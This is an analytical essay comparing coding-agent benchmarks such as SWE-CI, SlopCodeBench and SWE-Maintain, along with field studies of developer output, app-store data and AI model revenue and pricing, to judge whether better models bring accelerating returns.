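*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing software instead of an empty folder. Its 100 tasks come from 68 Python projects. In each task, the agent gets an old version of a project and has to make it pass the tests of a later version, which is on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead. The agent has up to 20 rounds. In each round, the model first acts as an architect, reading the failing tests and writing at most five requirements, and then as a programmer, changing the code to meet them.

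Progress after each round depends on the number of tests passed. Let n₀ be the number that pass at the start, n\* the number that pass in the target version and n the number that pass now. The score is then

a = (n − n₀) / (n\* − n₀)

If a project starts with 400 passing tests and the target passes 500, a version that passes 475 scores 0.75. If a version passes fewer tests than the project started with, the formula divides the loss by the starting 400 instead of the gap of 100, so a version that passes only 300 scores −0.25.

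EvoScore is a weighted average of these scores over all rounds:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱ·aᵢ / Σ γⁱ

Every round counts equally when γ is 1, and later rounds count more as γ increases. Suppose one agent scores 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 over four rounds, while another scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The first agent leads 0.525 to 0.5 if γ is 1, but the second leads 0.60 to 0.49 if γ is 1.5. When Chen and colleagues raised γ, the GPT, DeepSeek and MiniMax models fell in the rankings, the Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose, and the Claude models barely moved.

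Weighting the late rounds rewards agents that keep making progress, but it doesn't isolate good design. An agent that writes messy code can still score well if it is good at working in messy code.

Chen and colleagues also counted the tasks in which an agent never broke a passing test. Of the 20 models in the paper, only the two Claude Opus models managed this in more than half of their tasks, and most managed it in fewer than a quarter. Journal du Net's *Dette technique*, which describes a version of the study with 18 models, reports rates of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, 51% for Opus 4.5, 37% for both Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5, and 23% for GPT-5.2.

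These rates probably understate what the models can do in ordinary use, because SWE-CI's instructions forbid the agent from running tests. A separate system runs them between rounds, so the agent can't find out what it has broken until the next round. The port of Bun succeeded largely because its agents could run the tests, see the failures and fix them.

### Whether the top models pull away

According to Chen and colleagues, AI models' ability to maintain code is improving at an accelerating rate. Each company's newer models always scored higher than its older ones, and the gains were markedly larger for models released since the start of 2026. The acceleration they describe is in progress over time, not in returns to capability.

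Both benchmarks tested Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, whose time horizons on METR's suite were 293 and 719 minutes. That is a gain of about 1.3 doublings, or six to seven ECI points if Epoch's original conversion still holds. Opus 4.6 did much better on SWE-CI, where its share of tasks without a regression was 25 points higher. Journal du Net's rough estimates put its EvoScore at 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.60–0.65 for Opus 4.5. On SlopCodeBench, Opus 4.6 improved much less. Its core pass rate was 10 points higher, but it strictly passed only one more of the 196 checkpoints, and its erosion was slightly worse.

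Two models are too few to show whether a curve bends, and GPT-5.2 is a poor choice for a third. Willison described it and Opus 4.5 as having crossed the same capability line in late 2025, but GPT-5.2 avoided regressions in less than half as many SWE-CI tasks as Opus 4.5. On SlopCodeBench, the coding version of GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead of Opus 4.5 on strict passes. Differences between companies' models can easily hide any effect of general capability.

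A score that allows no regressions can also create a jump by itself. If every task lasted 20 rounds and each round had the same independent risk of regression, the published rates would imply the following.

| Model | Tasks without a regression | Rounds with a regression, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 1.4 |

The first column rises by 28 points in the first step and 25 in the second. But for a team that repairs each regression as it appears, the first step avoids 3.8 repairs per 100 rounds and the second avoids 1.9, so the second is worth half as much. The first column is a better guide for a team that can use the result only if no round caused a regression.

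Chen and colleagues also report that stronger models finish in fewer rounds, which gives them fewer chances to break something. If Opus 4.6 needed only 8 rounds per task, its 76% would imply a risk of about 3.4% per round, the same as Opus 4.5's over 20 rounds. The whole difference between the two would then come from Opus 4.6 finishing sooner.

SlopCodeBench's three scores also show that relative gains look larger on a stricter measure. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, each score rose by 4 to 5 points, a relative increase of 6% in core passes, 20% in isolated passes and 38% in strict passes. The improvement would look like a breakthrough on a chart of strict passes but modest on a chart of core passes.

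Some benchmarks use partial credit to soften this all-or-nothing effect. *SWE-EVO* (2025) reports both the share of tasks that an agent solves completely and a "fix rate" that gives credit for partial progress. Any regression still reduces a task's fix rate to zero, so part of the effect remains. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) scores new functions and regressions separately. The agent's own code carries over through the benchmark's 98 milestones, and Orlanski and colleagues cite a fall in pass rates on the benchmark from 80% to 38%.

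### Broken code and badly designed code

When an agent does worse on later tasks, the tasks may be harder, the code it inherits may already be broken, or the code may work but be hard to extend. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes with a benchmark called SWE-Maintain. It has 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent makes the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier patches and once from its own. The task and tests are the same both times, so the difference in results shows the effect of the inherited code. The study covered five coding systems, each with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

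Agents' success rate on the new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code instead of the developers' code. When all earlier tests also had to pass, the success rate was 33.6% with the developers' code and 19.6% with the agents' own.

Most of the loss came from code that was already broken. In 68% of cases, the agent's own code was failing tests from earlier changes when the agent started the next change, and only 1.9% of these cases ended with every test passing. When the starting code passed all earlier tests and didn't already solve the next task, agents did at least as well with their own code as with the developers' (2.7 points better, confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1).

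Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave is mainly failing tests rather than code that is harder to maintain. The evidence that failing tests do harm is strong, but three small changes are too few to rule out slow decay. The typical developer patch changed 17 lines in a project of about 1,700. On tasks that agents solved from both starting points, they used about 3% more tokens when they started from their own code (confidence interval −3% to 8%). They had made only one or two earlier changes by then, so the result is compatible with no decay, but also with each change increasing the tokens needed for the next by about 2%. In the cost-growth model, even 2% per change adds up to a large increase over a long project.

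One of the study's examples shows how code with a design fault can pass tests for a while. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which lacks some names that the old code used. The developer had defined replacements once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next. Then a later change from the project's history added code that relied on the developer's definitions, and the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests on an unrelated task. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the agent, because the new code had been written for the developer's version, but the agent's fix was also too narrow.

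Longer sequences would make slow decay easier to detect. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) has agents redo a project's historical commits, then compares how fast measures of technical debt grow from release to release in the agents' version and the human one. This tracks accumulation over a longer period, but growth in static measures doesn't prove that the next change takes more work.

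### Late-2026 models

In October 2026, the SlopCodeBench leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page had no model newer than GPT-5.5, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra holds up better over many changes. Its figures also differ slightly from the paper's. For example, it lists GPT-5.5's verbosity as 0.27, while the paper lists it as 0.32.

The same page lists two related benchmarks with results for newer models. LibraryDesignBench measures how well agents design libraries (packages of reusable code) that other agents can use. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 48.9%, followed by Fable 5.1 with 47.5% and GPT-6 Astra with 45.1%. On Senior SWE-bench, which reports a "tasteful solve rate" on senior-level engineering tasks, Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5 tie for first place with 34.7%. No model has a large lead on either benchmark. The page shows only the top three models for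 each, so we can't tell from it how far ahead of older models they are.

### What else differs between the models

The harness can change the gap between models as well as their scores. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with a simple terminal harness, and the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4%. With Codex, OpenAI's own harness, they scored 54.7% and 52.1%. The gap shrank from 13 points to less than 3, so a curve of value against capability could look quite different depending on the harness.

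The choice of harness also affects results in multi-round work. In SWE-Maintain, the share of later changes that left every test passing with GPT-5.6 Luna ranged from 9.5% with Agentless, a fixed pipeline, to 29.0% with OpenHands, an agent platform, when each built on its own earlier code. SWE-CI uses the same harness for every model, but that harness may suit some models better than others. SlopCodeBench mostly uses each company's own harness, which is closer to how customers work, but its scores then reflect the quality of the harness as well as the model.

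Prompts can matter as much as the choice of model. The prompt against common faults lowered GPT-5.5's erosion by 0.28, slightly more than the gap between the best (0.49) and worst (0.76) of the 15 models under the standard prompt. With good instructions, a company could get cleaner code from an older model than it would from a newer one with poor instructions.

The Ruby on Rails project (2026) found differences in style between models that did not predict which tasks a model would solve. Claude Opus 5 wrote the wordiest changes of the models compared, at 1.65 times the median for the task. GLM 5.3 reran the tests about 20 times per run, while most models reran them three to six times.

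The models also differ in cost. SlopCodeBench limited each run to two hours but did not limit spending. Opus 4.6 cost $3.17 per checkpoint and GPT-5.5 cost $1.51. A team that spent the difference on extra tests and cleanup might get better code from the cheaper model.

Contamination (test material in a model's training data) is a particular problem for SWE-CI and SWE-Maintain because both use public project histories. If a newer model was trained on the target version of a project, it could reproduce the structure that later changes need, which would look the same as good foresight. Orlanski and colleagues wrote their problems by hand to avoid this, but some resemble well-known tools, and the problems have since become public.

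Finally, most of the software in these benchmarks is small. The median project in SWE-Maintain has 14 modules, and in SlopCodeBench agents start from scratch. An agent can read a program that small in full before each change, but it can't do that with a million-line product, so a clear structure should save it more work in the larger product. The benchmarks may therefore underestimate the value of good design to the companies with the largest codebases.

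### One fixed successor for every version

A stronger experiment would separate the model that writes the code from the agent that later changes it. Several models would build the same system from the same unpublished specification, with equal budgets, and human engineers would build another version. One fixed agent would then make the same later changes to every version. If those changes took less work in one version than in another, the difference couldn't come from the ability of the agent making them. SWE-Maintain also holds the task and agent fixed, but it compares each agent's code only with the developers' code, and no agent takes over another agent's work.

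Every version of the codebase should pass the same tests before the successor starts work on it. Otherwise, the inherited failures that Pan and colleagues found would hide any difference in design. The researchers should separately record the cost of any repairs needed to pass these tests, because a customer would have to pay for them too.

If the successor makes a long series of changes to each version, its own code gradually replaces the original, making the versions more alike. To avoid this, each builder could keep working on its own version. After every ten changes, the successor would make one test change on a copy, and the researchers would record that change's cost and defects, then discard the copy. If each of the builder's changes raises the cost of the next one by 1%, the test change costs about 1.5 times as much after 40 changes as at the start. At 2%, it costs about 2.2 times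 as much. A difference that SWE-Maintain could not reliably detect after one or two changes would then be large.

The experiment would still need many repetitions. In SlopCodeBench, GPT-5.5's cost per checkpoint averaged $1.51, with a standard deviation of $0.81. With that much variation, researchers would need about 450 test changes per builder to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in cost between two builders, but only about 30 to distinguish 1.5 times from 2.2 times. Comparing builders on the same test changes would reduce these numbers, because much of the variation comes from the tasks.

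The choice of successor also affects the result. A very strong agent might handle any code structure, and a very weak one might fail on every version, so either could hide real differences between the versions. An agent may also find code written by its own company's models easier to work with. The researchers should therefore use at least two successors from different companies and give some of the test changes to human engineers.

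To measure returns, the builders should be equally spaced on a capability scale, such as four models from one company at ECI 150, 155, 160 and 165. Suppose the same set of later changes, including repairs to whatever the successor breaks, costs $1,000 in the first model's version and $900, $750 and $500 in the others. Each step up the scale then saves more than the one before ($100, $150 and $250), so returns to better design accelerate.

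## What better models have delivered in software output and revenue

Researchers can't hold a codebase fixed in that way with field data, but they can measure things that benchmarks leave out, namely the amount of software that developers ship, whether anybody uses it, and what customers pay for the models.

### Three generations of coding tools

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete, which GitHub launched in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Sync agents, from early 2025, write code while the developer supervises. Async agents, from May 2025, work on a task alone and return a pull request.

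Developers often adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the tool's effect. Demirer and colleagues used a matched event study to reduce this bias. They paired each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier, after a similarly active 12 weeks. Going back a year kept the comparison group mostly free of people who were using agents privately. For each pair, they measured each developer's weekly output relative to that developer's earlier average and took the difference. The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting is over.

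Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Sync agents brought the total gain to about 140%, and async agents brought it to about 180%. The total gain was only about 50% for the number of projects developers worked on, and 30% for releases, the numbered versions they publish for users. The table shows what each generation added.

| Output | Autocomplete | Sync agents | Async agents |
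|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not reported |

The gains in commits and projects grew from the first generation to the second and then shrank. The gains in pull requests kept growing, though the count includes requests that nobody merged. Releases are the measure closest to value for users, and their second gain was twice the first. But the difference between those two gains has a standard error of about 5 points, so they could be almost equal.

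Some of the measured effect may still be due to busy periods. When Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, commits rose by 23%. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so 23 points is a rough upper limit on the bias. That is small compared with the effect of sync agents but large compared with that of autocomplete.

The three generations are unequal steps in model capability. Nearly three years passed between autocomplete and the first widely used sync agents, but async agents followed only about three months later, and both kinds of agent ran on models of similar strength. The third column therefore mostly measures the value of letting an agent work alone. Autocomplete adopters had also been more active, making about 18 commits a week compared with 6 for the agents' adopters, and less active developers gained more from every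 tool. Even among sync agents, the gain in commits ranged from 43% for GitHub's agent to 199% for Claude Code, whose users may have been more skilled.

### The same users with a newer model

One part of the study comes closer to isolating the model's effect. Demirer and colleagues looked only at developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, and followed them through 2025. These developers' gain in commits fell and then levelled off while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's top models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in late November. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model didn't change during the period, had no such rise.

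This looks consistent with the step-shaped view, in which one release changes little and the next brings a jump. It also fits Willison's impression that models crossed a line at about that time. But the data end in December, only a few weeks after the model's release, and they count commits, which had risen far more than software releases throughout the study. Opus 4.5 also cost a third as much as its predecessor, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, so developers who pay by use could afford to run it far more. Demirer and colleagues cite separate evidence that weekly messages to agents in Cursor rose by 44% after Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out, mostly for more complex tasks. A lower price alone would not obviously shift people towards harder work, so better models probably explain part of the jump.

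### How much extra code reaches users

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a chain of six stages, from lines of code to releases. At each stage, developers combine what the previous stage produced with effort of their own, such as reviewing changes or deciding what to publish. The estimated elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which is close to the fixed proportions of Amdahl's law. If the previous stage produces A times as much and the developer's effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

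G = [0.75·A^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

where 0.75 is the estimated weight on the previous stage's output. However large A becomes, G stays below 1.59.

Applying the formula five times gives the effect on releases. A 228% increase in lines of code, the figure for autocomplete, leads to 9.1% more releases, close to the 10.2% that the study measured. Even unlimited code would raise releases by only 9.5%, so on this model autocomplete had already delivered almost all the gain in releases that writing code faster could bring. The larger gain from sync agents must have come from help at later stages, such as preparing pull requests.

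Returns from better coding models diminish steeply until AI takes over more of the work, as with Amdahl's law, where the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the overall gain. A model that could be trusted to review and release its own work would avoid most of the gains being lost in the steps after coding.

The elasticity is uncertain. It depends heavily on the sharp drop from 228% for lines of code to 51% for files changed, and lines of code are the least reliable measure because AI code tends to be wordier. Kwa considered values below 0.5 implausible for Anthropic's researchers, but he assumed that people move their time to wherever it helps most, while this calculation keeps their effort at each stage fixed.

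### More apps without more use

To see whether people used the new software, Demirer and colleagues also looked at new products in app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled over a similar period, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. But the total use of new products in their first three months did not increase in any of these stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

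Measured by total use, the return on this extra software has so far been about zero. The extra apps may be worse, or people may have only so much time for apps, in which case total use would stay flat even if the new ones were excellent. Demirer and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations. The rising share of unpopular apps doesn't rule out better matches between apps and users, though they argue that it does. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, a third more apps still find an audience.

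The stores also leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies. Much of the value of better design and fewer bugs would probably be in that software, because companies keep changing it for years.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of software at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support products to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. The company set no limit on their spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

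The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase may have come from other changes at the company, so He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate from this comparison is a 46% gain. Two other methods, which treat the company-wide rise of early 2026 as unrelated to AI, put the average effect of adoption at only 14–18%, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

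The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the added pull requests were not just the old work cut into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat. Automated reviewers took over much of the checking. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%.

Proponents of accelerating returns expect some gains to come late, including the ability to skip review without more failures. The company may have achieved some of this, but reversals only reveal obvious failures. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, while new features rose 2.1-fold. The researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or for new ones in AI-written code, and they couldn't rule out damage to the codebase that appears more slowly.

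The study can't show which models produced the gain. He and colleagues tried to measure a jump after the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They repeated the test for August 2025, when none of the three came out, and found an effect just as large. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 that month, so August isn't a perfect comparison. But AI use and output were rising so steadily that almost any date could have looked like a turning point.

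They emphasise experience instead. Developers' output was 1.51 times its earlier level after three months of AI use and 1.99 times after nine. But many developers started using AI in the summer of 2025, so their later months of use coincided with better models. Demirer and colleagues favour better models as the explanation, because the effect of autocomplete didn't grow while its model stayed the same. That comparison is useful but not decisive, because delegating work to an agent probably takes longer to learn than accepting suggestions.

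Returns to spending diminished. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests rose 1.7-fold, so the average cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. Each additional pull request cost roughly $45, which may still be well worth paying because an engineer's time is expensive.

He et al. regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was unusually keen on AI and had many new projects. They also stress that counting pull requests doesn't measure what the added code accomplishes.

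### What an ECI point is worth in revenue

Revenue gives the strongest apparent support for accelerating returns. AI Futures fits an exponential curve that links the ECI to the annual revenue of the leading model developer. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points, or

R(C) = R₀ · 10^((C − C₀)/15)

where R₀ is revenue at an index of C₀. Each point multiplies revenue by about 1.17. If a company earns $5 billion a year at an index of 150, the next point adds about $0.8 billion. At 165 it earns $50 billion, and the next point adds about $8.3 billion. By this measure, a point near the top is worth ten times as much as one 15 points lower.

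The fit doesn't show that capability caused the growth. The index has risen by about 15 points a year while revenue has grown about tenfold a year, and anything else that grew tenfold a year would fit the index just as well. AI Futures says its method leaves out profit margins and the share of computing power that companies use to serve customers. It also expects revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. If revenue grew sixfold a year and the index still rose by 15 points, each point would correspond to 13% more revenue instead of 17%.

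Wider adoption is probably the largest confounder. Suppose that over 15 points a company gets four times as many customers and each pays 2.5 times as much, so revenue grows tenfold, or about 17% per point. If the new customers came only because they had heard about the product, capability accounts for only the 2.5-fold rise, or about 6% per point. A 2.5-fold rise over 15 points could as easily be linear as exponential. But some customers joined because the model had become good enough for their work, so excluding all customer growth would understate the effect of capability. The real figure in this example is between 6% and 17%.

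When demand exceeds a company's computing capacity, the company can sell more by installing more chips, even if the model stays the same.

Lower prices are a smaller problem. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language models is just above one, so a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10% and revenue hardly changes. Customers also use much of the money they save to buy better models. The average price they paid stayed roughly flat even as the price of a given level of intelligence fell, according to Bay Area Science's summary of a talk on the same research, also titled *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*.

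AI budgets can also grow at their own pace. An Atlanta Fed (2026) survey found that US firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. That rise of about 50% is far below the leading developer's revenue growth. The survey covers AI spending in general, not just models. Still, a developer whose sales grow several times faster than its customers' AI budgets must be taking a larger share of those budgets or finding new customers.

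### Why a slightly better model can earn far more

Revenue can shift to the best model even if that model does only slightly more work than its rivals. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained a similar pattern among performers in his 1981 paper *The Economics of Superstars*. Audiences don't see several mediocre concerts as a substitute for one excellent one, and recordings let a single performer serve a huge audience at little extra cost. Together, these turn small differences in talent into very large differences in income.

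AI models meet both conditions to some extent. Running a weaker model twice may not fix a subtle bug, and a developer can serve any number of customers with copies of one model if it has enough chips.

Suppose a finished coding task is worth $20 to a company, and each failure wastes $50 of an engineer's time. Model A finishes 90 tasks in 100 and costs $0.50 per task. Model B finishes 92. Before paying for the model, the company gains $1,300 per 100 tasks with A and $1,440 with B. The difference is $1.40 per task, so the company should be willing to pay up to $1.90 per task for B, nearly four times A's price, even though B finishes only 2% more tasks.

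If every customer is like this one and A's developer can't charge less than $0.50, B's developer can charge just under $1.90 and win every customer. It goes from earning nothing to earning all of the market's revenue, while the total number of finished tasks rises by 2%. When somebody releases an even better model, B's revenue may collapse even though B works as well as before. A developer's revenue therefore depends on both its model's capability and its lead over competitors.

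This makes the revenue curve weaker evidence of how much users benefit. An extra ECI point may be worth billions to a company that takes the lead with it, while customers get only slightly more work done. If all AI developers gain the same point at once, none takes the lead, and customers may keep most of the benefit.

The superstar effect mainly describes how a market divides its spending, so it can't by itself explain growth in total spending on models. Rapid growth in that total would be better evidence that models have become more useful, though new customers would still account for some of it.

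*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses an adjustable parameter to set how the price buyers will pay changes with quality. At one setting, the price rises linearly with quality, and at others it levels off. Determining which setting is right would require sales data.

### Price premiums and switching

Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the price of cheap models halves about every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models about every 1.5 years, while flagship prices show no steady downward trend. If flagship prices stayed level, the ratio of flagship to cheap-model prices would grow more than sixfold in three years.

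We would expect a widening gap if the last gains in capability were especially valuable, but part of the gap may reflect cost. Du attributes the flagship result to reasoning models, which are priced much higher than others. These models also use more computing power per answer.

Customers also pay for things other than measured capability. The market study by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found that open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Yet their share of use stayed below 30%, according to a passage that whoisnnamdi quotes in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Closed models may have been better in ways the intelligence score doesn't measure, such as reliability on long jobs. Buyers may also have stayed with a supplier they trusted or whose tools they already used. Most firms concentrated their use on a single model,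 although the leading models changed often.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between models, found almost no relationship between a model's price and how much people used it. It suggests that customers use expensive closed models for work where mistakes are costly and open models for large volumes of less valuable work. *How should AI be priced?*, a theoretical paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, similarly predicts that customers with the most valuable uses will keep paying for premium models. If so, better models bring more than proportional returns mainly to customers for whom mistakes are costly.

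More recent data suggest the premium may not last. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models had about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic in mid-2025, at an average price of $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open models. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US companies had only 23% of the traffic, although their total use was still growing. The two shares aren't fully comparable, because the later one leaves out other companies' closed models. Traffic also understates their share of spending, since 23% of the tokens would still bring in about 70% of the money at 2025 prices.

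According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor's Composer 2.5 came third behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on several independent coding benchmarks and generally cost less to run than comparable models. The remaining premium for the leading models would help measure how much programmers value the last few benchmark points, but only if researchers could compare customers with the same work and the same costs of switching, which none of these studies does for coding models.

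### Whether products are improving faster

The blogger ethanding argues in *claude code is not making your product better* that products built with coding agents are not improving noticeably faster, though they should be if the agents are so valuable. His main example is Claude Code, which Anthropic builds using Claude Code. If the tool made its own team even 1.5 times as fast, he reasons, the team should be pulling well ahead of its competitors. Yet OpenAI released Codex months after Claude Code came out, and programmers still debate which is better.

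The example doesn't rule out a speed-up of that size. By his account, Anthropic had Claude Code to itself for seven months. At 1.5 times the normal speed, its team would have done 10.5 months of work, 3.5 months more than an equally good team without the tool. A strong competitor could catch up, especially by copying features that already worked. Once OpenAI's engineers also had a good agent, both teams could speed up without the gap growing. The close race is better evidence against a very strong feedback loop, in which each improvement to the tool greatly speeds up the next.

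He considers two other explanations. Growing complexity may be cancelling out the gains, or Anthropic's team may be so large that each engineer's gain is barely noticeable. He thinks either would confirm that writing code was never the bottleneck. But the first also supports the case for accelerating returns, since a model that kept the code simple would let the team keep those gains.

Ethanding's other evidence is mostly the experience of respected engineers. The founder of Sentry, a service that tracks software errors, complains that agents are poor at adding to complex software step by step and mostly produce bloat. Ethanding also says that AI use by engineers at the finance company Ramp reportedly costs as much as their salaries, but that as a customer he can't feel any difference from a year ago. He admits that improvement is hard to measure in a product that already leads its market,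 and that data on Ramp's sales or profits could change his mind.

One reader objected that the chart of engineers' output ends in the first quarter of 2025, before most developers had used agents. A developer quoted by Willison described Opus 4.5 and its successors as "an order of magnitude better" than models from months earlier. He had looked for projects they couldn't do, giving them work that would take him months, and they kept succeeding. Both accounts could be true, since a model can get much better at difficult programming without its users having better ideas about what to build.

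Developers report doing familiar work faster more often than taking on more ambitious work. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of what AI has let developers do, 45% of the 331 responses mentioned finishing the same tasks sooner, while only 6.3% mentioned larger or more rigorous projects. These shares don't measure how much each benefit was worth, and one ambitious project could matter more than many small time savings.

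Ethanding does expect agents to help new products reach an ordinary level of quality quickly and cheaply. The data from He and colleagues fit this distinction. AI adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories the company had created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason. Models that worked as well in older code as in newer code could bring established companies a large further gain, even if they were no better at starting something new.
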